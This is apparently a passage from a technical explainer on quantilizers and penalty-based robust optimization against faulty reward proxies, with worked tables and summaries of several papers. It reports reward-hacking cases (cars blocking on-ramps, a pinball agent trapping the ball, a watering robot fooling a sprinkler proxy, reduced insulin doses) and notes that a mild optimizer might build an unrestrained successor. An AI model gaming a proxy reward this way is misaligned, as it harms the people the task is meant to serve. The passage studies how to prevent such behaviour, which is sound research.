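Taylor also showed that a quantilizer solves a maximin problem. Write π₀(a) for the base probability of action a, π(a) for the probability the agent gives it, and r̂(a) for its proxy score. Let c(a) be the amount by which the proxy overrates the action, which is negative if the proxy underrates it. Suppose the average size of the error under the base is at most k:

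Σ π₀(a) |c(a)| ≤ k.

The agent's true value is its proxy value minus Σ π(a) c(a). An adversary who wants to lower this has a limited budget of errors. Overrating action a by one unit uses up π₀(a) of the budget and costs the agent π(a), so the best place to spend the budget is the action with the largest ratio π(a)/π₀(a). If M is that largest ratio, the agent's guaranteed value is

Σ π(a) r̂(a) − kM.

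For a fixed M, no action can have more than M times its base probability. The policy with the highest proxy value therefore gives the top-scoring action M times its base probability, does the same for the next one, and continues until no probability is left. The actions it uses have a total base probability of 1/M, so the policy is a quantilizer with q = 1/M. This is true for every M, including the best one, so the agent only has to find the q that maximizes the average proxy score of the top fraction q, minus k/q.

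Suppose the robot knows ten ways to tidy the study, all equally common among people who tidy studies, and the proxy scores them from 10 down to 1. With k = 0.5, the guarantees are:

| The robot samples from | Average proxy score | Deduction | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The top one | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| The top two | 9.5 | 2.5 | 7 |
| The top three | 9 | 1.67 | 7.33 |
| The top four | 8.5 | 1.25 | 7.25 |
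| All ten | 5.5 | 0.5 | 5 |

Always taking the top action guarantees no more than copying people at random does. The robot does best by choosing among the top three actions. Adding an action raises the guarantee as long as the action's proxy score is above the current guarantee, which is true of the third action (8 against 7) but not of the fourth (7 against 7.33). If k is below 0.1, the robot should maximize the proxy, and if k is above 4.5, it should imitate the base distribution.

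It follows from these formulas that the robust-value rule in "Over-conservatism: what worst-case planning gives up" is also a quantilizer. That rule deducts δ times the probability of the model's most likely answer. If there are n answers and the base gives each of them 1/n, then M is n times that probability, and setting k = δ/n makes the two deductions equal. With three answers and a budget of 1.5, the even split between the top two answers is the quantilizer with q = 2/3. A uniform base is an odd choice for a language model, since most strings of words are nonsense. (The water-filling policy is not a quantilizer for this base, because it gives better answers more probability.)

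### Other errors, other penalties

Changing the limit on the proxy's errors changes both the deduction and the kind of caution that results. In this table, c is again the amount by which the proxy overrates an action, and χ² is the chi-square divergence of the policy from the base.

| Limit on the errors under the base | Deduction | Best policy | Most the proxy can overrate a one-in-a-million action |
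|---|---|---|---|
| Average size at most 1 | M | A quantilizer | 1,000,000 |
| Root-mean-square size at most 1 | √(1 + χ²) | Above a cutoff, the ratio to the base rises in proportion to the proxy score | 1,000 |
| Average of exp(c) at most 1 | KL divergence from the base | Base probability times exp(r̂), rescaled | 13.8 |
| Every error at most 1 | 1 | A maximizer | 1 |

With a root-mean-square error of 1, the robot chooses the top three of the ten ways of tidying with probabilities 0.54, 0.33 and 0.13, which guarantees a value of 7.37.

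The last column shows what each method assumes about rare actions. Developers who train language models usually subtract a KL penalty, which protects against errors that grow only with the logarithm of an action's rarity. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that this penalty does not help when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not rare enough to ignore. Suppose the base takes an action one time in a million, and an agent takes it 1% of the time. The KL penalty is only about 0.08, while the chi-square deduction is about 10 and the quantilizer's is 10,000. If the proxy overrates the action by 1,000, the agent gains about 10 on the proxy, and the KL penalty offsets almost none of that gain.

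Real reward models may not be this bad. *Catastrophic Goodhart* found light-tailed scores in the reward models it tested, and proved that light-tailed errors do no harm if they are independent of true quality. But Gao and others saw quality fall under heavy optimization. *Catastrophic Goodhart* attributes this to errors that are not independent of quality, since the answers a proxy overrates most may have features that people dislike.

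### Entropy and KL penalties as adversaries

Many reinforcement learning algorithms reward the agent for the entropy of its behaviour, which keeps it from settling on one action. Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, prove that reward plus entropy equals the policy's lowest value over a set of objectives. The set contains

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) − log q(a | s)

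for every policy q. In their example, one action earns 2 and the other earns 1. An agent with the entropy bonus chooses the first with probability 0.73. The adversary's best reply is to set q equal to this policy, which makes both actions worth 2.31, so the agent has nothing to gain by changing its probabilities.

This set is an odd model of a faulty proxy because −log q is never negative, so every objective in the set scores every action at least as high as the original does, and the original is not in the set. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, avoid the problem by using the KL divergence from a uniform base, which differs from negative entropy only by a constant. With two actions, this subtracts log 2 from every reward in the set. The agent behaves as before, but the set now contains the original objective, along with others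 that raise the score of one action and lower the score of the other.

Brekelmans and colleagues show that a penalized policy earns at least its penalized score under every objective in the corresponding set. They say that *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021) covers any convex penalty but does not describe the set of objectives. Esther Derman and others instead started with a set and derived the penalty.

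These results explain why the penalties make agents more robust, but they give little reason to prefer one penalty to another. If almost every penalty is right for some robust problem, a designer still has to work out which problem resembles the errors in their proxy.

### Proxies that correlate with the true objective

One answer is to assume only that the proxy is correlated with the true objective during ordinary behaviour. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define a proxy as a reward that has a positive correlation κ with the true reward over state-action pairs, sampled as a reference policy would visit them. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

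In their traffic simulator, a few autonomous cars drive among human drivers, and the true objective is to shorten everyone's commute. Average speed is a good proxy for this objective when cars drive normally. But an agent that maximizes average speed parks cars on the on-ramps, which keeps highway traffic moving freely but prevents the cars behind the parked ones from reaching their destinations.

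In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) plan for the worst objective among all those with correlation κ to the proxy. Suppose the proxy and the true objective are each rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. Let P be the agent's value on the rescaled proxy, and let χ² be the chi-square divergence of the agent's occupancy measure from the reference policy's.

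1. Every objective in the set equals κ times the proxy plus √(1 − κ²) times a remainder e. The remainder also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and is uncorrelated with the proxy.
2. The agent earns κP from the first part. The adversary chooses e, making it low where the agent goes more often than the reference policy does, and high where it goes less often.
3. The agent's total departure from the reference policy has size √χ². Part of the departure, of size P, is in the direction of the proxy, where e has no effect. By Pythagoras' theorem, the rest has size √(χ² − P²).

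The agent's guaranteed improvement on the reference policy, in standard deviations of the true reward, is therefore

κP − √(1 − κ²) √(χ² − P²).

Laidlaw and colleagues had already proved a simpler lower bound,

(P − √(1 − κ²) √χ²) / κ,

and built a training method on it called occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO). The table compares the two for the ten ways of tidying, with κ = 0.8.

| Policy | P | χ² | Exact guarantee | Simpler bound |
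|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the top action | 1.57 | 9 | −0.28 | −0.29 |
| Top three, equally likely | 1.22 | 2.33 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Top six, with odds 6:5:4:3:2:1 | 0.99 | 1.06 | 0.61 | 0.46 |

Even with a correlation of 0.8, the highest-scoring action could be worse than copying people. The policy in the last row differs from the base mostly in the direction of the proxy, so the adversary has little to exploit.

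The exact guarantee is never lower than the simpler bound. But for any policy that improves on the proxy, both are positive under the same condition, P² > (1 − κ²)χ², so they certify the same policies as free of reward hacking. The exact formula matters for choosing among those policies.

Liu and colleagues also study a linear version, which is meant to exclude worst-case objectives that nobody would hold. It assumes that the true objective is a weighted sum of known features with non-negative weights. The designer can see from the worst-case weights which features the policy is most vulnerable to.

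### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties in the traffic simulator and four other environments. In a pandemic simulator, the proxy omitted the political damage from lockdowns. In a glucose monitor for people with diabetes, the proxy counted the cost of insulin instead of the patient's health. They also trained a language model on a small reward model and used a larger one as the true reward. In a grid world, a robot watering tomatoes could stand in a sprinkler that made all the plants look watered. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with traffic and glucose in thousands.

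| Environment | Proxy alone | Reference policy | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −57.4 | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −29.6 | −12.3 | −12.2 | −11.2 |
| Glucose | −599 | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 9.16 | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomatoes | 2.35 | 5.86 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

The glucose result shows why it matters what the penalty measures. An agent that gives slightly less insulin each time is close to the reference policy at every step, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. A penalty on occupancy measures captures this drift because it depends on the states the patient reaches. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, this penalty is equivalent to a penalty on actions, so the language-model row compares only KL with chi-square, and the difference there is small.

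These figures use the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which a designer couldn't know in practice. Liu and colleagues instead picked the correlation whose policy had the best worst-case value, but they acknowledge that no principled method exists for selecting κ. The correlations they chose ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose.

In the same five environments, their max-min policy had higher worst-case returns than ORPO and remained competitive on true reward. For the traffic and pandemic environments, they also drew 1,000 linear objectives at each of several correlations. The max-min policy had the highest average and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations. The linear version did best when the worst case was restricted to features it had trained with, but did less well when the test used other features. In the language-model task, an ensemble of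 reward models improved only a little on the reference policy.

The new method's lead on worst-case scores is unsurprising, since those scores come from the same kind of set it optimizes against. True reward is a fairer test, and the advantage there is smaller. Some of the gain also came from better training of a network that both methods use to estimate how much more often the agent visits each state-action pair than the reference policy does. The original ORPO trained this network too little, and its agent reached situations the reference policy never did. Training the network more thoroughly improved ORPO's worst case too.

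### What the guarantees depend on

All these guarantees need a base distribution that we have reason to trust. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking at random from a large heap of apples, one of them rotten, which is safe even if nobody has inspected any particular apple. But it also raises the question of where trusted distributions come from. If one person in a thousand who tidies a study throws away something irreplaceable, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 might do so one time in ten.

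The error bound is also hard to check. A designer could ask people to score 1,000 actions drawn from the base and compare their scores with the proxy's. Suppose the proxy overrates one action in 10,000 by 5,000 points. That action alone adds 0.5 to the average error, but a sample of 1,000 would miss it about 90% of the time.

None of the base-relative guarantees covers actions that the base never takes. Errors on those actions don't affect the average or the correlation, so the adversary can make them arbitrarily large. A quantilizer therefore never tries such actions. This protects it from unprecedented disasters but also prevents it from using unprecedented good ideas. MIRI adds that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value.

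Repeated choices weaken the guarantee further. If an agent samples from the top half of the base distribution at each of ten steps, a particular sequence of actions can become 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely as it was under that distribution. Vanessa Kosoy's *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to whole policies, under an assumption that generalizes independent harms at each step, and gives a polynomial-time algorithm. Another option is to apply Taylor's argument to occupancy measures. If the proxy's average error over the state-action pairs that the reference policy visits is at most k, then a plan's value is at least its proxy value minus k times the largest ratio of the plan's occupancy measure to the reference policy's. The amount subtracted doesn't multiply from step to step. This bound assumes that harm adds up over individual state-action pairs, so the state has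 to record any history that affects whether an action is harmful, such as how often it has been repeated.

### Carey's experiments

Taylor's bound limits the proxy's errors in both directions. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) studies a weaker condition, in which the proxy overrates actions by at most k on average but may underrate some of them. Carey's reason, also given in *When to use quantilization*, is that teachers may forget to mention some possible failures but should not leave out mistakes they often make themselves.

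If the proxy can underrate some actions, the adversary can overrate others by more, because the errors offset each other in the average. For example, if the proxy may underrate each of the ten ways of tidying by up to 1, the adversary can underrate the bottom seven by 1 and overrate the top three by 4 while keeping the average error at 0.5. The guarantee for the top three then falls from 7.33 to 5, and the robot does better by sampling from the top five, which guarantees 6. If the proxy can underrate actions without limit, only exact imitation of the base has any guarantee.

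Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks. The agents learned to imitate the demonstrations that scored highest on a faulty proxy:

- In Mountain Car, a car had to get out of a valley quickly, but the proxy rewarded it for being further to the right. An agent that maximized the proxy stayed on the right-hand hill and never reached the finish.
- In Hopper, a one-legged robot had to travel forwards, but the proxy rewarded it for leaning forwards. The maximizer fell over.
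- In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game's score, and the designer didn't want the player to trap the ball between two bumpers. The maximizer trapped it there.

The quantilizers earned more true reward than the maximizers in all three tasks. They did much better than plain imitation in Hopper, with q = 0.01, but somewhat worse in the other two tasks. This pattern does not match the theory, in which a guarantee applied only to Video Pinball. The agents learned from a few hundred to a few thousand demonstrations and only approximated a true quantilizer, so these early experiments are weak evidence about what the method could do with a better model of human behaviour.

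### Setting the amount of optimization by measurement

A designer who picks q by hand has little basis for the choice. Jeremy Gillen, whose 2023 essay *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* is among the posts on LessWrong's *Quantilization* page, argues that q should depend on how reliable the agent's picture of its goal is:

1. The agent learns a probability distribution over objectives from examples of good and bad behaviour.
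2. Tests on examples it hasn't seen put a limit on its average prediction error for ordinary plans.
3. If the agent makes no plan more than 1/q times as likely as it ordinarily is, the average error grows by a factor of at most 1/q. (The error measure has to be shifted so that it is never negative.)
4. The agent considers every objective that is consistent with this larger error, and chooses the mixture of plans with the best worst case.

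The result is often a quantilizer, but sometimes it leaves out the plans with the highest estimates because those estimates are too noisy. Gillen sees two advantages. The agent optimizes harder as its understanding of the goal improves, and the designer doesn't have to specify all of human values, because the agent only needs to recognize when it is uncertain. The second advantage depends on the agent being uncertain where its estimates could be wrong. The tests in step 2 cover only ordinary plans, and a learned model can be confidently wrong about unusual ones, so the factor of 1/q is the only protection against such errors.

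One commenter asked why people would want to solve this robust problem rather than one of the many others that some penalty solves. Gillen answered that its bound can be measured instead of guessed. That is an advantage over a hand-picked q, but rare errors are still hard to detect from a sample.

A mild optimizer might also build a successor that is not mild. MIRI's summary suggests that a quantilizer will avoid this if handing over to a maximizer would be bizarre under its base distribution. That is plausible if the distribution describes people tidying studies, but less so if it describes software engineers, whose work includes writing optimizers. Gillen concedes that quantilizers do not always avoid building such successors, and suggests also penalizing plans that give the agent much more power than expected.

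Another commenter pointed out that developers would always be tempted to let the agent optimize a little more. Each step would bring a visible gain, and the harm might appear only after they had gone too far. Gillen answered that developers may be slightly less inclined to change a calculated value of q than one picked by hand.
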